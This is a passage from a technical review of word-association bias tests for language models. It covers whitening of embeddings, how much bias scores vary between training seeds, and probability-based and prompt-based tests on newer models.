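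4. Build the whitening matrix W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ. It divides each direction by its standard deviation. The small constant ε, set to 0.001, stops directions with almost no variance from blowing up.
5. Replace every word vector x in the test with z = W(x − μ), then calculate d and p as usual.

If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, step 4 divides the first by 10 and leaves the second almost unchanged. Subtracting μ in step 5 removes whatever all vectors share.

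In the invented model above, whitening divides the frequency coordinate by 3. "Flower" becomes (−1, 1) and "pleasant" becomes (1, 1), so their cosine is 0. All the scores are then zero. Whitening removes the false reversal but does not recover the true association, because it gives frequency and pleasantness equal weight regardless of which one the test is meant to measure. In a real model with hundreds of directions, a single frequency direction would affect the scores far less.

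Ono and colleagues chose the ZCA version of whitening because it moves the vectors the least of all the transformations that equalise the variance. This choice doesn't affect an association test, because any two ways of whitening the same data differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves cosines unchanged. The straight-line distance between two whitened vectors equals the Mahalanobis distance that Azarpanah and Farhadloo tried. Azarpanah and Farhadloo had to estimate that distance from a few dozen attribute words, whereas whitening uses a sample of up to 100,000.

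### Ten tests on seven models

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original association tests, C1 to C10, on seven models before and after whitening. Two were static embeddings (word2vec and a small version of GloVe), and three were standard transformers (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT). The other two were versions of BERT and RoBERTa with further contrastive training, which pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. To get a word's vector from a transformer, they took up to 20 Wikipedia sentences containing the word, averaged the top-layer vectors of its tokens in each sentence, and then averaged the results across sentences.

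After whitening, 48 of the 70 results kept their significance status at the 0.05 level, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The total number of significant results fell from 44 to 42, so whitening changed which biases the models appeared to have but had little effect on how biased they looked overall.

The table gives the scores for GPT-2 and BERT before and after whitening, followed by the lowest and highest scores among all seven models.

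| Test | GPT-2 | BERT | All seven, before | All seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | 0.25 → 1.13 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.25 to 1.54 | 1.10 to 1.32 |
| C2: instruments and weapons | −0.87 → 1.05 | 0.34 → 1.11 | −0.87 to 1.63 | 0.15 to 1.34 |
| C3: race | 1.24 → 0.57 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 0.48 to 1.24 | −0.30 to 0.93 |
| C4: race | 0.94 → −0.33 | 1.19 → 0.31 | 0.21 to 1.32 | −0.33 to 1.07 |
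| C5: race | 0.91 → −0.27 | 1.18 → 0.41 | 0.22 to 1.32 | −0.27 to 1.04 |
| C6: gender and career | 0.30 → 0.59 | 0.99 → 1.21 | 0.30 to 1.89 | 0.59 to 1.81 |
| C7: mathematics and arts | −0.58 → 0.69 | 1.54 → 1.51 | −0.58 to 1.54 | 0.09 to 1.51 |
| C8: science and arts | −0.54 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 1.15 | −0.54 to 1.14 | 0.50 to 1.15 |
| C9: illness | −0.01 → 1.55 | 0.92 → 0.83 | −0.01 to 1.38 | −0.78 to 1.55 |
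| C10: age | 1.25 → 1.15 | 1.45 → 1.00 | −0.07 to 1.45 | 0.09 to 1.15 |

The best evidence that whitening improves the measurement comes from the two harmless controls, C1 and C2. Whitening raised the number of significant results on these tests from 10 of 14 to 13 of 14. GPT-2 linked weapons with pleasantness before whitening (−0.87) and instruments with pleasantness afterwards (1.05). The earlier score clearly reflected the geometry of the vectors rather than anything the model had learned about weapons.

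Comparisons with human similarity ratings support the same conclusion. The rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs rated for relatedness, and from 0.10 to 0.41 on SimLex-999, a stricter list. BERT and RoBERTa also improved on both lists, but by less.

Eight of the twelve results that lost significance were from race tests. All three race tests lost significance in BERT, and two of the three did in GPT-2. The average race effect across all seven models fell from 0.81 to 0.47. Eight of the 21 race scores rose, all in RoBERTa and the two contrastive models, although Ono and colleagues describe the decrease as systematic.

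They do not claim to know why race effects shrink. Word frequency is a plausible cause in BERT. It explains GPT-2 less well, because rarer names were no less pleasant in that model, yet its race effects still fell by 0.67 to 1.27.

C4 and C5 may also be less independent here than they should be. The two tests use different pleasant and unpleasant words, yet Ono and colleagues report identical scores for them in both static embeddings (1.32 before whitening and 0.81 after in GloVe, 1.31 and 0.78 in word2vec). The code may have used one attribute list for both tests.

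The three gender tests moved in the opposite direction in GPT-2. Its scores on C7 and C8 changed from clearly negative to clearly positive, and its score on C6 doubled. None reached significance, but with eight words on each side, the p-values came fairly close to it (0.13, 0.09 and 0.05). GPT-2's near-zero gender effects in the five-model comparison may therefore be partly due to its geometry.

### Do the models agree more after whitening?

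If geometry were the main reason that biases fail to replicate across models, removing its effect should make the models agree. Ono and colleagues do not count how often the models agree, but their appendix lists every score. Before whitening, the scores of all seven models have the same sign on five of the ten tests (C1, C3, C4, C5 and C6). After whitening, they have the same sign on six (C1, C2, C6, C7, C8 and C10).

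The total rises only slightly after whitening, but the list of tests changes a lot. All three race tests drop out, and two gender tests, the age test and the second harmless control join. Excluding the two harmless controls, the models agree on four social tests before whitening and four after, but only C6, the link between gender and career, is in both groups.

Before whitening, C3 was the only test with a significant effect in all seven models, so a researcher using raw cosines would have concluded that racial bias replicates better than any other association tested, including the link between flowers and pleasantness. After whitening, C1 is the only test that is significant in all seven, and C3 is significant in only three.

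Geometry therefore explains some failed replications but not all. It accounts well for GPT-2's failures on the controls and on mathematics, science and the arts. On race, the models disagree only after whitening, which suggests that they had agreed partly because their vectors shared a distortion. The models also disagree more on C9 after whitening, with scores from −0.78 to 1.55, but that test was already unreliable.

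Whitening has a clearer effect on the models' ranking. The next table compares each model's anisotropy with its average score on the eight social tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Results that changed significance, of 10 | Social average, before | Social average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
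| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| BERT, contrastive | 0.386 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, contrastive | 0.475 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages falls from 0.78 to 0.33. BERT's lead over GPT-2 shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17, and GPT-2 is no longer last. Much of the apparent difference in bias between these models came from how well cosine similarity worked on each of them.

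The study did not include ELMo, OPT or BLOOM. BLOOM is the most interesting omission because its gender scores were near zero under every cosine variant, while its word probabilities favoured gender stereotypes. Running the tests on whitened BLOOM vectors would show whether its gender stereotypes were hidden in the same way as GPT-2's.

### Other ways around the problem

Timkey and van Schijndel propose a simpler correction, standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. This corrects for single oversized coordinates but not for coordinates that rise and fall together. After standardisation, cosines matched human similarity ratings more closely, and the upper layers no longer looked much worse than the lower ones.

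In an older approach, Mu and Viswanath subtract the average vector and then remove the few directions with the greatest variance, about one for every hundred dimensions. This rule of thumb worked across several static embeddings, but they note that the best number to remove depends on the embedding and the task.

Wolfe and Caliskan applied this method to GPT-2 in *VAST*. In GPT-2's top layer, eight coordinates made up more than 80 percent of a vector's length. For words in the template "This is", the model's pleasantness scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.32, but removing eight directions from the vectors raised the correlation to 0.76.

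The deleted directions seem to carry information about sentence structure that helps GPT-2 choose its next word, but this information is irrelevant to an association test. Wolfe and Caliskan found that these directions predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better than the rest of the vector did (F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of 0.62 and 0.59).

VAST and whitening both indicate that GPT-2's raw cosines hide associations, but their results conflict on at least one race test. Whitening lowered all three race effects in GPT-2. In VAST, eight of the ten tests became more stereotyped, so at least one of the three race tests must have as well. The two studies used different sentences, which may partly explain the conflict. Wolfe and Caliskan also warn that the effects for names, in particular, vary with the number of directions removed, so neither study settles how strong GPT-2's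 race effect is.

In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) leave the vectors unchanged and replace the cosine with a score from a linear classifier. They train the classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones. It finds the direction that keeps the two groups as far apart as possible, and a word's score is its position along that direction. A coordinate that is the same for all words adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out when the test subtracts one group's scores from another's.

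Separating the two lists proves little, because a linear classifier can almost always separate 50 points in a space of several hundred dimensions, even with random labels. The direction it learns has to be tested on other words. In a test against human pleasantness ratings of 399 words, the direction beat cosine similarity in the top layer of all five models.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Learned direction |
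|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |

They then built 4,096 sentences that described a person with twelve adjectives, such as "young", "thin" and "affluent", and measured how each choice of adjective moved the vector of the final word, "person". If geometry were the only obstacle to replication, this method should have produced consistent results across the five models, but it did so for only two of the twelve contrasts. "Heterosexual" scored as more pleasant than "homosexual", and "cisgender" as more pleasant than "transgender", in all five models, although the size of the second effect ranged from 0.09 in T5 to 1.34 in ALBERT.

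The other ten contrasts each changed sign between models. For example, "young" scored above "old" in GPT-Neo (0.50) but below it in ALBERT (−0.68). "White" scored above "black" in three models and below it in two.

Some of this disagreement must come from the test itself. "Smart" against "stupid" is close to a harmless control, since one word is plainly positive and the other plainly negative, yet its effect was 0.02 in ALBERT and −0.01 in T5. With twelve adjectives in one sentence, a single adjective may barely affect the vector of "person". The adjectives were also always in the same order, because testing every order would have required about two trillion sentences. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that models disagree for reasons other than geometry.

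*ML-EAT* reports average cosines, which let a reader see when almost all of them are close to 1, but it does not correct the vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, almost all of the averages are close to 1, and cosine similarity may be unusable. This concern does not apply equally to every size of GPT-2, since GPT-2 XL passed the flowers and insects control.

### How far to trust the whitened scores

The average cosine is a poor guide to which scores are wrong. RoBERTa's average cosine is 0.954, almost as high as GPT-2's, but only one of its ten results changed significance. Word2vec has the lowest average cosine of the seven models, at 0.059, and three of its results changed. Across the seven models, the correlation between average cosine and the number of changed results is only about 0.3.

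This matches the simple examples, in which a large constant coordinate raises every cosine but does not change d, while a coordinate that varies between words can distort d without raising the average cosine. A check for anisotropy should therefore measure how much the dominant directions vary across the tested words, as well as the average cosine.

Whitening reduced word2vec's effect size for mathematics and the arts from 0.97 to 0.09, even though its vectors had little anisotropy to correct. It also slightly lowered the model's correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353, from 0.69 to 0.66. Without the evidence that usually justifies whitening, it is hard to call the lower effect size more accurate.

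In the contrastive version of RoBERTa, whitening lowered the score on the instruments and weapons control from 1.47 to 0.15, which was no longer significant. Whitening restores this same undisputed association in GPT-2, so it is not a neutral correction, and a researcher would have to check C1 and C2 both before and after applying it.

Whitening also requires choosing a reference text and a value of ε, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one of each. The value of ε can matter a great deal for directions with little variance. If a direction has a variance of 0.00001, exact whitening multiplies it by 316, but with ε at 0.001 the factor is about 31. Such directions may hold fine distinctions of meaning or mostly noise, and a different ε would change how much weight they get.

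The reference sample does not quite match the test words either. For transformers, it comes from 100,000 sentences, while each test word has a vector averaged over up to 20 sentences. Whitening guarantees equal variance in all directions only for the reference sample, so the test words' vectors can still vary more in some directions than in others. Ono and colleagues report near-zero average cosines after whitening, which shows that the procedure worked on Wikipedia vectors but is weaker evidence that it worked on the names and attributes in the tests.

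The amount of anisotropy depends on how one samples the vectors. Ono and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.821 for BERT's top layer. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled single tokens from Wikipedia and found no average above 0.51 in any layer. If Ono and colleagues averaged each sentence into one vector, that could explain the gap, because sentence averages resemble one another more than single words do.

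Whitening sometimes lowers performance on whole sentences. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation with those ratings fell by about 0.06 in BERT and in its contrastive version, though it rose by 0.17 in GPT-2. These losses matter little for a word-level test, but they are a reason for caution about whitening the sentence vectors that s-SEAT uses, even though Ono and colleagues suggest that their method would work there too.

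They recommend publishing raw and whitened scores side by side. This is good advice for comparisons between model families, because it lets readers distinguish effects that kept their sign in all seven models with both kinds of score, such as gender and career, from effects that looked universal only in the raw cosines, such as C3.

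## How much scores vary between training runs of one model

Husse and Spitz tested a single trained copy of each model. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 again on the same text with the same settings, the second copy would have had different vectors and somewhat different bias scores. A gap between the scores of GPT-2 and OPT is evidence about the two families only if it is larger than the expected gap between two copies of GPT-2.

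Separately trained copies of one model would differ because training depends on random numbers. The random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random number generator, determines the model's weights before training and the order in which the model sees the training text. Training changes the weights in small steps, so different seeds lead to different final weights, even when the copies predict text equally well.

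Psychologists measure a questionnaire's test-retest reliability by giving it to the same people twice and checking whether the scores agree. For language models, van der Wal and colleagues suggest retraining a model with another seed and repeating the bias test. The analogy is imperfect because the retrained model is in some ways a different model. If the scores disagree, the test may be unreliable, or the two models may have learned different biases.

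### Static vectors are fairly consistent

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained static embeddings with two algorithms (GloVe and skip-gram, a version of word2vec) on each of three bodies of text, using 32 seeds for each combination of algorithm and text. They scored each word against 23 gendered pairs such as "father" and "mother". One of their three scoring rules subtracts the word's cosine with "mother" from its cosine with "father", much as the WEAT does.

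For each word, this gives a grid with a row for every pair and a column for every seed. They summarised the grid with the intraclass correlation (ICC). With n pairs and k seeds, it is:

ICC = (MS_pairs − MS_error) / [MS_pairs + (k − 1) MS_error + (k/n)(MS_seeds − MS_error)]

Each MS (mean square) measures how much the scores vary between pairs, between seeds, or from other sources. The ICC is close to 1 if a word's score depends on the pair and hardly at all on the seed.

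Under all three scoring rules, most words had an ICC above 0.6, which Du and colleagues consider acceptable. Rare words tended to have lower ICCs. With skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words. This matters for race tests, which use many uncommon names, but the study covered only gender. It also did not calculate d, so it does not show how much the result of a complete association test varies between seeds.

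### Ten copies of BERT

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained five copies of BERT-base and five of BERT-large, changing only the random seed between copies of the same size. They ran May and colleagues' association tests on each copy, using both sentence vectors and the vectors of the tested words.

When the same model was trained with different seeds, the effect sizes often fell on both sides of zero. On some tests, two runs supported opposite conclusions about a bias, and an effect could be significant in one run but not in another. The result also often depended on whether the test used the sentence's vector or the word's. The effect sizes are plotted without a standard deviation for d, so the results show that seeds can reverse a finding but do not provide a margin of error for other studies.

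They also checked whether a clustering algorithm could separate the sentences for two concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, without labels. It often failed, and its success varied between copies and stages of training. If a model's vectors for pleasant and unpleasant sentences are not separate, small changes in the vectors can easily reverse the score.

The other two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this percentage over five copies.

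| Test | Items | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all | 4,226 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| StereoSet, gender | 496 | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| StereoSet, religion | 156 | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 3.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 516 | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 55.9 ± 2.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |

The overall StereoSet score is stable, but scores for single categories can move by several points. The copies still did about equally well on ordinary language tasks. For example, the standard deviation for judging whether a film review is positive was only 0.3 points for each size. Good performance on such tasks therefore does not show that a copy has typical bias scores.

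These figures also help interpret the earlier comparison of BLOOM-560M and OPT-350M on StereoSet. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or about 1 point for the overall score. OPT's overall lead of 4.1 points is about four times that. Its 3.2-point lead on gender is large compared with the variation in BERT-base but not in BERT-large. These comparisons assume that seeds affect OPT and BLOOM about as much as they affect BERT. Standard deviations estimated from five runs are also imprecise. For an estimate of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0.

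Van der Wal and colleagues contrast the high consistency of static vectors with the low consistency of BERT. The contrast is inexact because the two studies measured consistency differently, but it has a plausible explanation. Skip-gram training works directly on the products of word vectors, which are closely related to cosines. BERT is trained to predict words, and many arrangements of its vectors can produce the same predictions, as Aribandi and colleagues point out.

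### Professions in five training runs

Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured BERT's gender bias for each of 923 profession words. They gave the model sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They used five training runs with different seeds and averaged each profession's ratio over the second half of training.

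The averaged ratios correlated at about 0.60 between runs, and every pair of runs correlated above 0.40. If each run's score combines a part that all runs share with an independent part that varies by a similar amount in every run, a correlation of 0.60 means that about 60 percent of the variation between professions is shared and the other 40 percent is specific to one run. Under the same assumptions, the average of five runs would have a reliability of 0.88, from the standard formula 5r / (1 + 4r), where r is the correlation between runs.

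The ratios also kept changing within a run, long after the model's word predictions had mostly stopped improving. In RoBERTa, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio over the second half of training was between 21 and 95 percent of its average. For a profession with an average ratio of 2, that is between 0.4 and 1.9. A bias score can therefore depend on when developers stop training, as well as on the seed.

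Tang and Jiang found that how much the ratios vary between training runs has almost no relationship with how common the profession is or how confident the model is that a pronoun belongs in the blank.

Some of the variation came from a correction similar to the one in LPBS, which divided each ratio by the ratio BERT gives when the profession is hidden too. This baseline came from a single sentence and varied so much that it made some runs look far less stable than others. LPBS is less exposed to this problem because, if all the attribute words use the same template, the baseline adds the same amount to every word's score and cancels out of d.

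Complete association tests should be more stable than scores for single professions, because they average over many words. Averaging helps less if changing the seed shifts all the words in a group in the same direction.

### A difference that belongs to the model

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base in *The MultiBERTs*. They tested gender bias with Winogender, a set of sentences in which a program must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Winogender is a downstream test, which measures bias in a finished task, rather than an association test. The bias score is the correlation between the program's gender preferences for 60 occupations and the share of women in each.

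The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, while accuracy stayed close to 63 percent. Part of this range came from the small classifier that the program adds to BERT. Training the classifier also requires a seed, so Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers for each copy. The copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, but it would have been about 0.05 if only the classifiers had mattered. Roughly four-fifths of the variance in these averages therefore came from BERT itself.

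They then trained 25 classifiers on each of several copies. Two copies averaged 0.37 and 0.57, a significant difference (p = 0.009). By comparison, further training on text with swapped pronouns, a method for reducing bias, lowered the score by 0.16 on average. A researcher who compared one treated copy with one unrelated untreated copy could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the treatment, or miss a real improvement.

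Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, would also suit association tests. It draws a new set of seeds and test items at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the average score, and does this many times. The spread of these averages shows the uncertainty from both the seeds and the test items. In one comparison of two treatments, p was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. CEAT's p-value also leaves out the variation between copies of a model.

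### Recent studies of seeds

Results from BERT may not apply to left-to-right models such as GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the left-to-right model Pythia at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose training had become unstable. If a model family has only one public training run, that run could also be an outlier, and nobody could tell from its bias scores alone.

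Scores on the gender bias benchmarks, including the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, varied widely between runs. *PolyPythias* suggests that the cause is unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written items, rather than real differences in bias. For BERT, the Winogender results support real differences instead. Testing the models from different runs with two unrelated word lists for the same bias could help decide between these explanations. If the models that score high on one list also score high on the other, they probably do differ in bias.

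*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) varied the seed at a later stage, when models are trained to follow instructions. It measured cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement). Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but averaging over three seeds usually preserved the direction of the bias. Neither of these 2025 studies ran an association test on vectors.

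### Which gaps between the five models are large enough?

Without a published standard deviation for d, one can still calculate how much scores could vary between seeds before each gap stopped being significant. If every family's score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the gap between single training runs from two families must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, to be significant at the 0.05 level.

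If 40 percent of the variation between names is specific to one run, as the correlation of 0.60 suggests for professions, and the seed affects each name independently, then σ is about √(0.8/n) for two groups of n names and a small effect. That gives 0.32 for C6, which has eight names on each side, 0.18 for Occ and 0.16 for C3. The table applies these rough estimates to some of the w-SEAT scores.

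| Test | Models | Gap in d | Largest σ the gap could withstand | Rough estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3: race | GPT-2 and OPT | 1.45 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| C3: race | BERT and ELMo | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| C6: gender and career | ELMo and GPT-2 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| C6: gender and career | OPT and GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C6: gender and career | BERT and GPT-2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
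| Occ: gender and occupation | OPT and BLOOM | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Occ: gender and occupation | OPT and GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

ELMo's lead over GPT-2 on C6 and OPT's leads over GPT-2 and BLOOM on Occ are plausibly larger than seed noise. GPT-2's lead over OPT on race also appears well above seed noise, but it depends on the test variant, since the two models score nearly the same on CEAT. OPT's lead over GPT-2 on C6 is borderline. The gaps between BERT and GPT-2 on C6 and between BERT and ELMo on race are too small to interpret.

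The estimate of σ applies a figure for pronoun probabilities in BERT to cosines in other models, so it could be wrong by a factor of two or more. It is too low if changing the seed shifts a whole group of names together. For large scores it is probably too high, because d cannot exceed 2 and has less room to vary near that limit.

CEAT needs its own estimate of seed noise. Using real comments reduces the effect sizes in most of these models and probably reduces the seed noise as well. ELMo's lead of more than 1 over BERT on C6 would be distinguishable from seed noise even if σ were 0.39, but OPT's lead of 0.23 over GPT-2 would be distinguishable only if σ were 0.08 or less. There is no good basis for judging the smaller CEAT gaps.

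Running more tests on the same copies does not solve the problem. If a particular seed happened to weaken gender associations throughout GPT-2, both C6 and Occ would be affected. The earlier replications on BERT and GPT-2 have the same limitation because they mostly reused the public copies.

Researchers could measure the variation between training runs directly for two of the five families. The 25 copies of BERT are public, but they ignore capital letters, unlike the version used for the five-model cosine scores. Karamcheti and colleagues have released ten training runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, and the smaller is about the size of the model Husse and Spitz tested.

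## Running association tests on later generations of models

The cosine-based tests need a model's vectors, but many commercial chatbots released since BLOOM return only text. Some researchers instead test dedicated embedding models, which return a vector for any text. Others use the probabilities an open model assigns to the next word, or give a chatbot a written task and score its answer. Each alternative changes what the score measures, so a different result in a newer model may come from the change in method.

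### Vectors from dedicated embedding models

Companies offer embedding models mainly for search, as separate products from their chatbots, so a test of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small does not measure the vectors inside GPT-4. Biases in embedding models still matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, whose study is discussed below, cite an audit in which a résumé search based on embeddings favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons.

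Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five embedding models, from OpenAI, Cohere, Google, Microsoft (E5) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BGE). They used the single-category WEAT, which scores one word at a time:

ES(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

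The numerator is the association score s from the original test. This version has no second set of target words to subtract, and its permutation test shuffles the attribute words. The researchers scored 100,000 common English words against eight female words (such as "daughter") and eight male words (such as "son"). For race, they used ChatGPT to generate about ten words per group.

They also looked separately at 622 words that all five models place near the names of large technology companies. The table gives the share of words closer to the first list named in each heading, calculated from their counts.

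| Model | Male over female, all words | Male over female, technology words | White over Black, all words | White over Asian, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37% | 31% | 81% | 51% |
| BGE | 46% | 48% | 96% | 52% |
| Cohere | 67% | 81% | 85% | 49% |
| Google | 71% | 81% | 82% | 32% |
| Microsoft E5 | 86% | 90% | 91% | 75% |

(For BGE, the text and chart give 54 percent male for all words, while the table of counts gives 54 percent female. The model is close to balanced either way.)

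Most technology words are closer to the male list in E5 and in Cohere's and Google's models, while most are closer to the female list in OpenAI's model, and BGE is evenly split. But much of this difference comes from how the whole vocabulary leans in each model. In E5, 90 percent of technology words lean male, but so do 86 percent of all words. The share of male-leaning words is higher among technology words than among all words by 14 percentage points in Cohere's model, 10 in Google's, and only 4 in E5, though E5 looks the most biased of the five if one ignores the overall lean.

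The original test avoids this problem by comparing two sets of targets. If "engineer" leans towards the female list by 0.02 and "nurse" by 0.05, the single-category test counts both words as female. The original test subtracts one score from the other, so it counts "engineer" as the more male of the two.

In all five models, at least 81 percent of words are closer to the White list than to the Black list, but the choice of words in the lists could explain this agreement. The White list contains common words such as "American", "British" and "French", while the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Ethiopian". Ordinary vocabulary may lie closer to the more common nationality words.

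*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) stayed closer to the original design. Its targets were 20 job postings in "agentic" language, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Its attributes were the usual eight male and eight female words. Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran the test on embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, once with the job titles and once with the full descriptions.

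In all four cases, the agentic postings were closer to the male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The effect size for the titles was nearly the same in both families, at 1.42 for Gemma and 1.45 for Qwen3. This is good evidence that newer vectors still contain gender associations, but the materials made a large effect likely. Kitahara and Yamaguchi built the postings around published lists of masculine and feminine wording. The titles also name different kinds of job, such as "Regional Director" and "Patient Care Coordinator", so the title test is partly another test of gender and occupation.

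Six chat models also rated how well each job suited a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. Women received an average of 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones. The difference for men was smaller and not significant (6.85 and 7.11). When each model was analyzed separately, the difference for women was significant in three of the six.

When the chat models saw only the titles, neither difference in their recommendations was significant, even though the titles had given effect sizes above 1.4 in the vectors. The vectors came from separate embedding models, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi treat the vector results only as indirect support.

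Neither of these studies reports a harmless control such as C1, the flowers and insects test, so it is hard to tell whether the weak gender effect in BGE comes from the model or the method.

### Word probabilities

For open models, researchers can read off the probability of every possible next word. *RPAM* uses these probabilities in a measure called the Relative Probability Association Metric. It works as follows:

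1. Put a target word t, such as "man", into a template that begins "These words are associated:" and ends with the target followed by "and".
2. Record the model's raw prediction score z for each attribute word as the next word.
3. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1 across all the attribute words in the test.
4. Average the shares over each attribute list, subtract one average from the other, and calculate d as in the WEAT.

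The third step uses this formula, in which u runs over every attribute word in both lists:

p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ exp(z(u, t))

Suppose that a test has only two attribute words, "math" and "poetry". After "man", the model gives them probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, and after "boy", 0.0003 and 0.0001. The raw differences are 0.002 and 0.0002, which suggests that "man" has ten times the association with mathematics. But the model merely considers both words less likely after "boy". Converted to shares, both targets give 0.75 and 0.25, so they get the same score. (The probabilities are invented.)

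Converting raw probabilities to shares makes a large difference. In GPT-2, pleasantness scores for individual words correlated with human ratings at 0.79 when the researchers used shares and at −0.37 when they used raw probabilities. With a second template, intended for longer phrases, the correlations were 0.85 with shares and 0.02 with raw probabilities.

If both attribute lists contain n words, the formula for a target's association score simplifies to (2P − 1) / n, where P is the total share that goes to the first list. A few very likely words can make up most of P, so a list of 25 pleasant words may in practice work like a list of two or three. LPBS, the earlier score based on BERT's probabilities, has the same problem with its target words.

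All ten original WEAT effects are positive in GPT-2, GPT-2-Large, Mistral-7B and its chatbot version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The average effect size in GPT-2-Large is 0.95. In the whitening study, however, GPT-2's raw cosine scores were negative on four of the ten tests.

Whitening the vectors had also turned all four of those scores positive, so the two corrections agree on the controls and on gender. Their results differ on two race tests, C4 and C5, where GPT-2's scores are negative after whitening but positive with word probabilities. Whether GPT-2 is found to associate African American names with unpleasant words therefore still depends on the method.

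There are several reasons not to read too much into the perfect result:

- *RPAM* counts any positive d as a success, however small. By that standard, the best earlier method scored 0.82 on GPT-2, which corresponds to seven of the ten tests if there are no false alarms.
- The ten tests overlap. C4 and C5 use the same names, and C7 and C8 use the same arts words. Ten independent coin tosses would all come up heads about once in a thousand tries, but these tests are not independent.
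- The researchers chose the templates by trying out variations on GPT-2. They kept those that best matched human ratings and gave strong effects on the WEAT words, so GPT-2's results are partly a product of that tuning.

The Mistral results are more convincing because the researchers did not tune the templates on those models, although they used the same word lists. The choice of template still matters. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation with human pleasantness ratings was 0.71 with one template and 0.56 with the other.

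The study also compared the scores with the models' output. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated 398 words for pleasantness on a five-point scale, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with its probability-based scores. This is a stronger link to behaviour than most vector tests have shown. But most of the words were unrelated to social groups, so the comparison does not show that a high score on a gender or race test predicts biased text.

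### Prompts for closed models

Some companies release neither vectors nor full word probabilities for their chatbots. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the IAT into a written task, the LLM Word Association Test. The prompt gives the model two names, such as "Ben" and "Julia", and a shuffled list of words such as "office" and "wedding". The model has to write one of the names after each word.

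The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are family words) + (share of Ben's words that are career words) − 1

If "Julia" gets all seven family words and "Ben" all seven career words, the score is 1. In one published example, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "boy" and "girl". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

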